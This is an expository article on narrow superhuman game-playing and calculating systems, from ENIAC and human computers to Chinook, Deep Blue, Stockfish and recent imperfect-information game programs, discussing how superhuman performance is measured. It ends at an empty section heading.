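# Narrow superhuman systems, from calculators and Deep Blue to AlphaFold, as a precedent for superintelligence

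## What it means for a machine to be superhuman at one task

A machine is superhuman at a task if it performs that task better than every human under stated conditions. Electronic computers overtook human calculators in the 1940s, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later programs surpassed the best humans at Go, poker and predicting the shapes of proteins. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) treats superhuman performance on single tasks as an established fact. Yet AI researchers have not counted any of these machines as a superintelligence. Their value as a precedent for superintelligence depends partly on what was measured in each case and which humans the machine was compared with.

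A narrow system is built or trained for one task or a clearly bounded set of tasks. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building superintelligence, gives chess programs and AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, as examples. A narrow system can handle more than one task. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, lists DeepMind's AlphaZero under Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), but AlphaZero is still narrow because its designers chose those games and trained it separately for each. A general-purpose model is a single trained model that handles a wide range of tasks, most of which nobody specified in advance. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

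A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explicitly excludes AlphaGo and AlphaFold from this category. It also requires a superintelligence to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), usually cited as *Levels of AGI*, grades AI systems separately on how well they perform and how many things they can do. Its performance scale has six levels, from "no AI" at level 0 to "superhuman", which means better than all humans, at level 5. The three levels just below the top are "competent" (better than half of skilled adults), "expert" (90 percent) and "virtuoso" (99 percent). *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) uses this scale to rate AlphaGo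 as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. But the original table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, lists AlphaGo and Deep Blue one level lower, as virtuoso. It keeps the top level for AlphaFold, AlphaZero and the chess program Stockfish, perhaps because AlphaGo and Deep Blue each lost a game in their most famous matches. This disagreement about a program whose results are public suggests that the word "superhuman" needs finer divisions.

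### Grades of performance

A common scale for a machine's skill at a task has five grades. A subhuman system does worse than most humans, and a par-human system does about as well as most humans. A weakly superhuman system beats the best humans more often than not but still loses to them regularly. A strongly superhuman system beats everyone by a wide margin. An optimal system plays in a way that can't be improved, whoever the opponent is.

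The online strategy game Generals.io has examples of the first three. Two players expand across a grid, mostly unable to see each other's territory, and each tries to capture the other's base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a neural network trained by playing against copies of itself. At the start of training, such a network is subhuman because it moves at random and rarely finds the enemy base. An earlier program, zero v3, reached the top 25 of the public ranking, which makes it par-human compared with leading players, though it was far better than the ordinary visitor to the site. The finished network is a fair example of weak superiority, as it won 189 of 256 games against the player whom the community regards as the best of all time and 32 of 50 against another top-rated human. Stockfish is the obvious example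 of strong superiority, since no human now has a realistic chance against it in a normal game of chess. A program that plays tic-tac-toe without error is optimal.

Win rates alone do not distinguish weak superiority from strong superiority, because luck matters more in some games than in others. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, a program that plays Stratego, a board game in which each player hides the identities of 40 pieces. Ataraxos took 85 percent of the points against the most decorated player in the game's history. Good Stratego players have to randomise and take risks, so they lose to weaker players more often than good chess players do, and a margin that large is unprecedented at the highest level of human play. Even an exactly optimal player of a hidden-information game should be expected to lose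 occasionally to an opponent who moves at random, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

Optimal play is an odd top level for the scale because it is defined without reference to humans. In tic-tac-toe, two careful players always draw, so a perfect program cannot beat a careful child. The program is therefore not superhuman in the sense given above, even though no intelligence, however great, could play the game better.

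A program can be better than everyone at a game without playing perfectly. In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) measured how far a strong learner can fall short of perfection by applying AlphaZero's method to Connect Four. The game is solved, so a conventional program, or solver, can compute the best move in any position. In 60 games against itself, the learner chose a best move on 78.5 percent of turns and made at least one mistake in every game. On average, the first mistake came within the first two moves. From randomly generated positions, the learner agreed with the solver in only 33 of 56 cases. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since the solver scores quick wins above slow ones, but in the game they traced move by move, the true value of the position changed between won, drawn and lost.

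The pattern was stranger in Chomp, in which players take bites out of a rectangular grid and whoever has to eat the poisoned corner loses. On square boards of 9 by 9 and 10 by 10, the learner found every winning move in the traced games. On a 9 by 10 board, its agreement with the solver was 60.9 percent. Extra training on the solver's own answers raised that to 94.8 percent, but the same kind of training in Connect Four produced no flawless game. The experiment compared the learner with solvers, so it doesn't show how people would have fared against it. Chess and Go have no complete solver, so nobody knows how far the best programs for those games are from optimal play.

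### What an Elo rating measures

Where no solver exists, players' results against one another have to serve instead. The usual way to summarise them is the Elo rating, a number for playing strength that the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised. If D is a player's rating minus the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. With equal ratings D is 0 and the expected score is 1/2. With a lead of 400 points the exponent is −1, the denominator is 1 + 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should collect about 91 points from 100 games, which is ten points for every one that the opponent gets. Each further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again, so a lead of 800 gives about 0.99.

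The formula is an idealisation. *Some comments on the Rating system*, from an older handbook of the international chess federation (FIDE), describes it as a close approximation to the printed tables that the federation applies. FIDE's (2023) table gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.92 for gaps of 392 to 411 points. Favourites scored slightly lower in practice, at 88.2 percent in 836 games with a gap of exactly 400, according to *The Elo rating system*, an article by the chess software company ChessBase.

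A more serious limit is that the formula uses only the difference D. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would leave every prediction the same, so the zero of the scale is a convention. Games between players in the same pool fix the differences between their ratings, but nothing fixes the distance between two pools that rarely meet. The leading chess programs are rated 3600 and more on engine lists, while the highest FIDE rating a human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. Subtracting one from the other doesn't give a reliable measure of the gap, because engine lists rest purely on games between computers, as ChessBase's *Fritz 21 Handbook* notes, and FIDE's list rests on games between people. Elo is the scale and not the weight, as Guy Haworth wrote in a forum post quoted in *SSDF Ratings are 100% accurate* (Silver, 2004).

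The error can be large. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to choose chess moves without searching ahead and entered it on the website Lichess. It earned a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. According to the formula, that gap of 596 points means the network should score 97 percent against itself. Ruoss and colleagues offer three explanations. First, humans resign in hopeless positions, whereas programs play on, and this network sometimes failed to finish off games it had won. Second, the two groups rarely play each other, so their ratings may have drifted apart. Third, programs may take more advantage of the network's occasional tactical mistakes than humans do. The study does not settle which explanation matters most.

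Games between humans and engines would connect their separate rating pools, but only while the humans still score some points. The Elo formula gives no finite rating difference for a player who wins every game. FIDE's conversion table lists 800 points for a perfect score, but FIDE calls that figure notional. Once a program wins every game against people, more games can confirm that it is stronger but can't measure by how much.

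### Four yardsticks

People who claim that a machine has surpassed humans compare it with the best living human, a panel of experts, a physical measurement, or perfect play.

A match against the best living human is the most popular of these and the easiest to understand. Zhang and Sandholm used it for their program Obscuro, which plays Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only the squares that their own pieces can reach. Over two days Obscuro beat the top-ranked player on the website chess.com by 16 games to 4. Two equal players would produce a result at least that lopsided, in either direction, about once in 85 such matches. The result is decent evidence that Obscuro is stronger than that opponent when each player has three minutes plus two seconds a move, but weaker evidence that nobody could find a way to beat the program with more time to study it.

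Sokota and colleagues partly addressed this worry. They spread their 20 Stratego games over three weeks and told their opponent, Pim Niemeijer, that Ataraxos would not adapt to his play. They also paid him $1,000 for taking part and $100 for each win. He had the time and the motive to look for a flaw, and he won one game. Straka and colleagues instead left their network on the public ranking of Generals.io for two months, among 14,616 players. It came first in all ten weekly standings, and again when they recomputed the ratings from all 173,776 ranked games. Even with that many games, its first place was a statistical estimate. In the Elo versions of the ratings, the estimated chance that some other player was equally strong ranged from 0.3 to 25 percent, depending on how much weight recent games received.

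Testing a system against a panel of experts makes the result depend less on one person's form. In Barrage, a shorter version of Stratego with eight pieces a side, Ataraxos won four series of 50 games against three of the four top-ranked players, each a double world champion. Libratus, a poker program, faced several professionals in 2017 and beat them partly with very large bets that top players did not use at the time. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites this as evidence that such programs discover strategies instead of just executing known ones more accurately. Human experts can learn from those discoveries, and they acquire better tools, so a panel assembled ten years later may be a harder test. Genewein and colleagues see the same difficulty in any definition of superintelligence relative to humans, so they limit the hypothetical experts to the technology available in 2010.

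Physical measurements avoid this drift. A stopwatch can time a calculation, and laboratory experiments can locate the atoms of a protein whose structure a program has predicted. These measurements don't require a human opponent, so they still work when the program is better than every human. But a small error in a predicted structure shows only that the program is accurate. Calling it superhuman also requires knowing how well people do at the same task, so *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* bases its claim that AlphaFold is superhuman on a comparison with the most capable scientists.

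Perfect play is the strictest standard and the least often available, because someone must first have solved the game. It also measures something different from the other three standards. The Connect Four learner fails it in all 60 games, while a tic-tac-toe program meets it but cannot beat a careful opponent.

The table lists the main milestones and the standard used to judge each. It includes AlphaStar, which played the video game StarCraft II but fell short of superhuman performance. The latest entries all come from games with hidden information, where a player may have to consider an enormous number of possibilities. Texas hold'em poker has 1,326 possible hands, while Stratego has more than 10^33 possible arrangements of the pieces. These systems also needed modest computing resources. Training the Stratego version of Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars, Obscuro runs on ordinary consumer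 hardware, and the Generals.io network trained for seven days on four graphics processors.

| Year | Task | System | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1946 | Arithmetic | ENIAC | Physical measurement: time per calculation |
| 1994 | Checkers | Chinook | Best living human: Marion Tinsley, who withdrew through illness after six draws |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Best living human: Garry Kasparov, 3.5–2.5 |
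| 2007 | Checkers | Chinook | Perfect play: proof that the game is a draw |
| 2016–17 | Go | AlphaGo | Best living human: Lee Sedol, 4–1, then Ke Jie, 3–0 |
| 2017 | Two-player no-limit poker | Libratus | Panel of experts: four professionals |
| 2019 | Dota 2, with restricted rules | OpenAI Five | Best living humans: the world champion team, 2–0 |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Public ranking: above 99.8 percent of ranked players |
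| 2020 | Protein structure prediction | AlphaFold 2 | Physical measurement: structures from laboratory experiments |
| 2025 | Stratego and Barrage | Ataraxos | Best living human: Pim Niemeijer, 15 wins, 1 loss, 4 draws; panel of three Barrage champions |
| 2026 (match in 2024) | Fog of War chess | Obscuro | Best living human: top-ranked player, 16–4 |
| 2026 | Generals.io | Network of Straka and colleagues | Best living humans: 189–67 and 32–18; first in the public ranking |

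## How calculators outdid human computers

A multiplication problem has one right answer and a fixed procedure for finding it. A person and a machine that both follow the procedure correctly get the same answer, so the person can't make up for slowness with better judgement. They can differ only in speed, cost and how often they make mistakes.

### Multiplying two ten-digit numbers

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) gives 3,540,675,445 × 7,076,345,687 as an example of a single operation for a digital computer. A person working on paper starts with the last digit of the second number, 7. Seven fives are 35, so they write 5 and carry 3. Seven fours are 28, and the carried 3 makes 31, so they write 1 and carry 3. Eight more steps like these complete the first row, 24,784,728,115. The next digit, 8, produces a second row, shifted one place to the left, and each remaining digit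 produces another. Adding the rows gives 25,055,043,414,292,555,715.

Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by long multiplication takes 100 single-digit multiplications. Adding the carried digits takes nine additions in each of the ten rows, or 90 in all. The rows contain up to 110 digits in 20 columns, so summing them takes up to 90 more additions, plus up to 18 carries between columns. The total is at most 298 elementary steps, and slightly fewer in Turing's example because each number contains a zero.

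*Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) takes 80 seconds as a rough standard for multiplying two five-digit numbers by hand. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers involves four times as many single-digit products, so it should take a little over five minutes. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, did it in 2.6 milliseconds (*The ENIAC Story*, Weik, 1961), about 120,000 times faster. ENIAC used much the same method as a person, including a built-in multiplication table up to 9 times 9, but it multiplied all ten digits of one number by a digit of the other in a single 0.2-millisecond cycle. It added up the tens and units of these products separately, then combined the two totals at the end.

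Small error rates matter in long calculations. If someone gets each step wrong with probability p, the chance of getting a 298-step product right is (1 − p)^298. If, for illustration, a careful person makes one slip in 1,000 steps, that chance is about 0.74, and about a quarter of the products would be wrong. At one slip in 10,000 steps, about 3 percent would be wrong. Computing offices often gave the same calculation to separate teams and compared the results, which caught many errors but at least doubled the labour.

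Machines failed too. ENIAC had almost 18,000 vacuum tubes and lost one every day or two, according to the Computer History Museum. Still, in a full day of uninterrupted multiplying, it could have produced 33 million products. Some machines' failures were also easier to notice than a human slip, which leaves a wrong number that looks just like a right one. Kempf (1961) recalls in *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* that two relay computers at the Army's Aberdeen Proving Ground either ran without error or didn't run at all.

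### Computing as an occupation

Before the late 1940s, a "computer" was usually a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Modern History of Computing* describes human computers as clerks who calculated by effective methods, which are exact procedures that require no insight. Businesses, governments and research institutes employed many thousands of them.

The Army needed them for firing tables, which told gunners what angle to set for a given range. Each table rested on many calculated trajectories. Bullynck (2015), in *Programming men and machines*, gives the equations for the path of a shell:

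x″ = −F x′

y″ = −F y′ − g, where F = G(v) H(y) / C.

Here x is horizontal distance, y is height, v is speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A single prime means a rate of change and a double prime an acceleration. G is the air resistance on a standard shell at a given speed, H corrects for height, and C depends on the shape of the shell. These equations have no convenient exact solution. During the First World War the astronomer Forest Ray Moulton introduced numerical integration, which follows the shell in short time steps and repeats the same arithmetic at each one.

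In the early 1920s, artillery officers turned Moulton's mathematics into two printed forms and a list of instructions. To find the logarithm of F, a human computer looked up the logarithms of G and H, added them and subtracted the logarithm of C. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying the original numbers. The computer then added the logarithm of x′ and looked up the result in reverse to get F x′, the rate at which the air slowed the shell horizontally. Someone who could add, subtract and read tables could therefore calculate a trajectory without understanding differential equations.

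The recruits of the Second World War confirm this. Kathleen McNulty had a mathematics degree but had never heard of numerical integration when she started at the University of Pennsylvania in 1942. She told Fritz, in *The Women of ENIAC*, that the assigned textbook was little help and that she learned the work when someone showed her each step. Once the Army ran out of women with mathematics degrees, it trained women who had studied mathematics only at high school. At one point about 100 women worked in two shifts, and each shift took over the trajectories that the previous one had left unfinished.

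### Trajectories by hand and by machine

Weik and Kempf both report that a skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours to calculate the trajectory of a shell with a 60-second flight. The differential analyser, a machine that represented changing quantities by rotating shafts, took about 15 minutes. ENIAC took 30 seconds, half the shell's flight time. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* puts the human time at 12 hours, so the human figure is uncertain, and ENIAC was either 1,440 or 2,400 times as fast as a person. Its advantage was much larger for a single multiplication against a person working on paper, partly because the person calculating the trajectory already had a machine to do the multiplying.

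A firing table could require 2,000 trajectories. If each took a person 20 hours, 100 people working 48 hours a week would need more than eight weeks to compute them all, while ENIAC would need 17 hours. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because human computers had a shortcut for trajectories that differed only slightly from one they had already worked out. It also leaves out the weeks that ENIAC's operators could spend setting up and checking a new problem, so the machine's advantage depended on repeating the same calculation many times.

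*Before the ENIAC* (Polachek, 1997) reports that the backlog of tables kept growing even when more than 100 women students were working on it. According to *Faster, Faster*, a chapter of the computing history *Reckoners*, nobody could coordinate a computing team beyond a certain size. ENIAC came too late to help with the war, since the university did not dedicate it until February 1946.

### The falling cost of calculation

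Nordhaus placed manual calculation and machines on a single scale, with manual calculation as one unit of computing power. That is roughly the speed of adding two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplying them in 80. He compared the earliest machines mainly by how fast they added and later ones by formulas and standard test programs, then linked these measures into one index. One of the formulas, by the roboticist Hans Moravec, divides the information handled in an operation by the average time it takes, with seven additions for every multiplication. For a person, that average is (7 × 7 + 80)/8, or about 16 seconds.

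The Shape of Code's *How has the price of a computer changed over time?* (2025) notes that computers of every period can be compared by the price of a basic operation. An index that combines several measures could still drift over such a long period, so a colleague of Nordhaus checked it by running a trillion additions in 315 seconds and 100 billion multiplications in 60 seconds on a personal computer. Moravec's formula then rated the computer at 470 billion times manual calculation, close to the index's figure of 410 billion.

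Between 1850 and 2006, computing power per machine rose by a factor of about 2 trillion. The computation a dollar could buy, adjusted for inflation, rose by a factor of 7 trillion. The computation an hour's wages could buy rose by a larger factor, 73 trillion, because wages rose faster than prices.

Calculators gained nearly all of their advantage over human computers after about 1945. Mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk took nine minutes to add a long column by hand and a minute and a half with an adding machine, but somebody still had to key in every number. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric calculator operator in Japan, averaging 75 seconds against 120 in the addition contest. Electronic machines, which could pass results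 from one step to the next without a person, then left human calculators far behind.

Nordhaus warns that the figures before 1945 may contain large errors. Estimates for the same early machine differ by as much as a factor of three, though that hardly matters compared with a factor of a trillion. The index also leaves out much of what modern computers do besides calculate. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, find that the cost of computation has kept falling quickly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

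### What happened to the computers

Six of the women who had calculated trajectories became ENIAC's first programmers. Lila Todd, who had supervised a wartime computing section, returned to the Army's laboratory at Aberdeen after the war. She later programmed ENIAC and several of its successors, and retired in 1979. Others left when they married or had children. Fritz's interviews focus on women connected to ENIAC, so they are poor evidence about what happened to the rest. The end of the war would have eliminated many of these jobs anyway.

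The occupation of human computer did disappear. In 1961 the Computing Laboratory at Aberdeen employed 122 people, according to Kempf, including 51 mathematicians and 15 electronics engineers but no human computers. The laboratory was no smaller than the wartime group in Philadelphia, but its staff now prepared problems for machines and kept the machines running. In a 1947 lecture quoted by Tech Monitor, Turing had predicted that some of this work would be automated too, because electronic computers would take over any technique once it became routine.

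Machine arithmetic also created work that people had never done by hand in any quantity. John Mauchly, who proposed ENIAC, was a physicist interested in weather forecasting. Meteorologists of the 1930s already had equations for the weather but couldn't do enough arithmetic to make good use of them. ENIAC later did calculations for weather forecasts, atomic energy and wind-tunnel design. By 1961 banks were using computers for bookkeeping, transport companies for reservations and manufacturers for stock control. American spending on computing equipment rose from $10 million in 1953 to more than $1 billion in 1961.

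Nordhaus estimates that in 1900 the American economy had about 0.001 units of computing power per hour worked, rising to one unit by the middle of the century and a trillion by 2005. Because the extra calculations were worth less and less, he did not conclude that people were better off by a similar factor.

### The limits of a fixed procedure

A calculator computes whatever is entered, even if the entry is wrong. If someone swaps two digits in Turing's example and enters 3,540,657,445, the machine will return an exact product, but of the wrong number. The same weakness affected ballistic calculations. Moulton's method was attractive partly because a human computer could switch to a new table when experiments changed the figures for air resistance, then continue as before. But the procedure also ran without interruption if the table was for the wrong shell. An experienced person might notice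 that the range looked implausible, whereas ENIAC could detect the mistake only if a programmer had foreseen it and added a test.

Someone also had to decide what to calculate and how. A 1949 report from Aberdeen, which Bullynck quotes, stated that "the machine does not solve a problem" and that it would not invent the necessary sequence of operations. The person preparing the problem had to break it into elementary operations, fit it into the machine's memory and judge whether the answer was worth the time.

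These limits are relevant to why people don't regard arithmetic as a sign of intelligence. One explanation is that people stop calling a task intelligent as soon as a machine can do it. The early newspaper-style label "giant brains" gives this some support, because it suggests that large-scale calculation did at first look like thinking. Kempf rejected the label, but his reason was that a human mind must first find the method, not that machines could now calculate.

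The other explanation, that arithmetic lost its standing because people fully understood the procedure, fits the dates better. Artillery officers had reduced trajectory calculations to forms and table lookups more than 20 years before ENIAC. In 1942 the Army graded its human computers "subprofessional", even those with mathematics degrees. That grade may reflect the low status of women's work as much as a view about arithmetic, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, routine calculation already ranked well below the mathematics used to write the instructions for it. Morris and colleagues' scale later classified calculator software as "no AI", which is consistent with either explanation. The history of arithmetic can't fully distinguish the two explanations, because people had written down the whole method long before they built the machines. Chess is a better test, since no one could write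 down how a grandmaster chooses a move.

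## How search programs beat the champions of checkers and chess

Marion Tinsley dominated checkers for more than forty years but could not explain how he chose his moves. Jonathan Schaeffer, who led the University of Alberta team that built the checkers program Chinook, recalls in *Marion Tinsley* (1996) that he asked several times and learned only that Tinsley just "knew" the right move. Early AI researchers had hoped to imitate experts like Tinsley, but they struggled to find out what the experts knew and put it into a program. The programmers who eventually succeeded relied mostly on search, in which the computer tries out enormous numbers of possible continuations and needs only a rough way of judging where each one leads.

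### Minimax on a small tree

The possible continuations of a game form a tree. The current position is the root, each legal move is a branch, and the opponent's replies branch from each move. Suppose a program can play A, B or C, and its opponent has three replies to each. An evaluation function scores the nine resulting positions, giving higher numbers to those that are better for the program.

| Program's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Lowest score |
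|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 4 | 6 | 1 |

Move B could lead to a 9, the highest score in the table, but a sensible opponent would choose the reply that leads to 2, so B is worth only 2. A is worth 3 and C is worth 1, so the program plays A. This method is called minimax because it picks the maximum of the minimum scores. In a deeper tree, the program works upwards from the bottom, taking the lowest score wherever the opponent moves and the highest wherever it moves. If every line reaches the end of the game, the scores are wins, draws and losses, and the chosen move is perfect. Otherwise, the quality of the move depends on the accuracy of the evaluation function.

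If each position has b legal moves and a program looks d moves ahead, counting each player's moves separately, the search ends in b^d positions. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking six moves ahead means scoring 35^6, or about 1.8 billion, positions.

### Alpha-beta pruning

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move while scoring fewer positions. In the example, the program scores all three replies to A and finds that A guarantees 3. It then scores the first reply to B and gets 2. B can't be worth more than 2, because the opponent can always choose that reply, so the program skips the other two. The first reply to C gives 1, so the program skips the rest of that row too, having scored five positions instead of nine.

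Alpha is the score the program can already guarantee itself, and beta is the score the opponent can already hold it to. The program stops searching a position as soon as the position's value must fall outside these limits. The program needs only alpha for this small tree, but it uses both for deeper trees.

The saving depends on the order in which the program examines moves. If it took them in the order C, B, A and read each row from right to left, it would have to score all nine positions. With the best order, it needs to examine every reply to a good move but only one strong reply to each bad one. The tree then branches fully only at every other level, which reduces the work from about b^d to about b^(d/2) and lets a program search roughly twice as deep with the same effort. When d is even, the exact minimum is 2b^(d/2) − 1 positions, which is 5 for the example and 85,749 for six moves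 of chess.

A program can't know the best order of moves before it searches, but Regan describes in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* how programs approximate it. They search one move deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous round. They also try moves that refuted similar lines, and they store the scores of positions that can arise by more than one route. Pruning alone reduces the effective number of moves per position in chess to about six. Later programs reduced it to below two by searching unpromising moves less deeply, but this can make them overlook a move that a full search would find.

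### What people supplied

The classical evaluation function was a weighted sum of features that people had chosen. In chess, a pawn counted as 100 points, a knight or bishop as 300 to 350, a rook as about 500 and a queen as 850 to 1,000. If a program had a rook worth 500 and its opponent had a knight worth 320, it started with an advantage of 180, then added or subtracted points for features such as an exposed king or a pawn close to promotion. Chinook's function had about two dozen main components. Its programmers tried to set the weights automatically but got better results setting them by hand.

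A score is misleading if the search stops in the middle of an exchange, so programs keep searching until the position is quiet. This took a lot of specialised work. Chinook's programmers found that one tactic, giving up one piece to capture two, caused about half of the program's serious misjudgements, so they built a table of eight million patterns to detect it.

People also supplied opening books, collections of good early moves taken largely from published analysis. Chinook's programmers had the program check a large book for months before the 1994 title match, and it corrected several hundred positions.

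Endgame databases needed less human judgement. A computer lists every position with one piece and its result, then every position with two pieces, and so on. Each new position leads either to one whose value the computer has already worked out or to a repetition, which is a draw. In chess, such a database showed that a rook could hold out against a queen for much longer than experts had thought. In 1978 the computer scientist Ken Thompson challenged the grandmaster Walter Browne to win with the queen against the database. Browne failed once, studied the position at length, and then succeeded on the fiftieth move, the last one allowed.

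### Chinook against Tinsley

Tinsley lost only seven games in the last 45 years of his life. When Schaeffer played Chinook's tenth move in a 1990 exhibition match, Tinsley told him, "You're going to regret that." Chinook was searching about 20 moves ahead and rated its own position better. Tinsley won, and his notes show that he had seen the win by move 11. Chinook would have had to search 60 moves ahead to find it.

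Chinook qualified that year to challenge him for the world title, but the checkers federations refused to let a computer play for it. Tinsley was bored with human opponents who only tried to draw, so he resigned his title and agreed to play Chinook anyway. The federations then created a separate man-machine championship. Tinsley won the 1992 match by four wins to two, with 33 draws, according to the University of Alberta's *1992 Man vs. Machine World Championship*. Three of Chinook's losses came from mistakes in the opening, and the fourth was a forfeit.

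The rematch took place in Boston in August 1994. After six draws, Tinsley resigned the match and the title because of his health. Doctors diagnosed cancer within a week, and he died the following April. His resignation made Chinook the first program to win a human world championship in any game, a victory Schaeffer (2019) calls bittersweet in *World Checkers Champion*.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) dates superhuman checkers to this match between Chinook and Tinsley, but six draws suggest only that the two were about equally good. The evidence from other opponents is stronger. Chinook lost seven of 99 tournament and match games in 1992, but only one of 152 against masters and grandmasters in 1994 and 1995. It drew a match with Don Lafferty, whom its programmers considered the second-best human, and won the next with one win, no losses and 31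 draws. These results show slight superiority at most, and Chinook could no longer be tested against Tinsley.

### From superhuman to solved

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved in *Checkers Is Solved* that checkers ends in a draw if neither side makes a mistake.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions, far too many to list, so the team worked from both ends of the game. Its endgame databases covered all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer, and games soon reached these positions because players must capture when they can. Other programs searched forward from the start. To prove that a player can avoid losing, they had to consider every reply by the opponent but find only one adequate move for the player at each turn. The stored proof contains about 10^7 positions, each backed by a search of roughly 10^7 more. The forward search therefore took about 10^14 steps,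 or one for every five million possible positions.

The databases for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996, but only a month in 2001 on faster computers. The team checked its results for errors, and other researchers independently verified some of the results.

Chinook can now guarantee at least a draw from the start of a game, against any opponent. Researchers call this a weak solution because it doesn't give the value of every position. If an opponent makes a losing mistake, the proof may not include a way to win, so a different program might beat ordinary players more often. Chinook's programmers already understood this in 1994, when they made it favour draws that people would find hard to hold. In a test match that year, it won three games against the official world champion, Derek Oldbury, from positions it had calculated to be draws.

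The same approach is not feasible for chess with current methods. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that chess has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers.

### Deep Blue's two matches with Kasparov

Deep Blue was mainly a very fast alpha-beta searcher. Its chip designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, originally wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, Thompson's chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) reports that the 1997 version used 480 custom chips. By then the designers cared less about speed than about fitting a detailed evaluation function onto each chip, including terms to correct known weaknesses of computer play.

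Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes. With 35 legal moves per position, plain minimax would reach that total before completing a search seven moves deep. Alpha-beta with perfect move ordering would search about 13 moves deep, which is also the depth given for Deep Blue in a chart that Regan discusses. The machine searched some forcing lines much further.

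Deep Blue won the first game of its 1996 match with Garry Kasparov, the first time a world champion had lost to a computer under tournament conditions. Kasparov then studied the computer's weaknesses, won three of the remaining five games and drew the other two to win the match 4–2. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, an account on Schaeffer's university website, reports a consensus that his advantage would have grown if the match had continued.

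In the 1997 rematch, Kasparov won the first game and Deep Blue won the second. After three draws, Deep Blue won the last game in 19 moves and the match by 3½–2½. Kasparov suspected that the machine had received human help in the second game (*Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, chess.com), but no proof emerged.

Kasparov's complaint about preparation has more substance. He asked for records of the machine's earlier games against grandmasters and did not get them, according to *Deep Blue vs. Kasparov*, an article by the chess retailer House of Staunton. *Man vs Machine*, on Kasparov's own website, stresses that IBM's programmers and chess experts altered Deep Blue between games. Human players adjust between games too, but Kasparov had won in 1996 by learning how the machine played, and these changes made that harder. Chinook's programmers had used similar tactics against Tinsley. They concealed the program's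 new opening book and changed its style before the match, so most of Tinsley's preparation was probably wasted. Neither match cleanly tested a fixed program against an opponent who had been able to study it.

IBM declined Kasparov's demand for another match, which left only six games as evidence, three of them draws. If the players were equally strong, Deep Blue would have had an even chance of winning at least two of the other three, so the score is almost no evidence of who was better. Over both matches, Kasparov led by 6½ to 5½, although the machine had improved between them.

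Regan rated the moves instead of the results, using the chess engine Rybka 3. Deep Blue's moves in 1997 were rated 2850, give or take 190, and Kasparov's 2585, give or take 260. This supports the view that Kasparov played below his best, since his official rating peaked at 2851. But the ranges overlap, and the method partly measures how closely a player's moves resemble Rybka's. The method also rated Deep Blue about 300 points above Kasparov in 1996, when Kasparov won comfortably.

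### Stronger engines on ordinary computers

Chess programs were more clearly superhuman by the mid-2000s than in 1997. In 2002 the program Deep Fritz drew 4–4 with Vladimir Kramnik, one of the world's best players, and in 2003 Kasparov drew matches with two other programs. The results then became one-sided. The chess machine Hydra beat the grandmaster Michael Adams 5½–½ in 2005, and Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 in 2006. In 2009 Pocket Fritz, running on a mobile device, scored 9½ out of 10 in a tournament against human players.

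Hardware explains only part of the improvement. Regan cites an experiment in which a modern engine on a smartphone easily beat a ten-year-old engine running on hardware 50 times faster. A user in the forum thread *SF18 finally coming* (2026) lists a speed of about 1.3 million positions a second for the free engine Stockfish 15.1 on an older desktop computer. That is less than a hundredth of Deep Blue's speed, but Stockfish is stronger because it prunes its search and evaluates positions better.

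In 2020 the developers of Stockfish added a small neural network to evaluate positions, and in 2024 they removed the handwritten evaluation function. The network still works inside an alpha-beta search. According to Stockfish's release notes, version 18, released in January 2026, is stronger than any human even on old or low-end computers and can search more than 500 million positions a second on the fastest hardware. The Stockfish team reports that version 19, from September 2026, gained up to 44 Elo points in tests against version 18.

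In May, the testing group CCRL (2026) rated the earlier Stockfish 17.1 at 3792 on the separate scale for engines. Thinking times were equivalent to about two minutes a game plus a second a move on an ordinary desktop processor.

### What carried over

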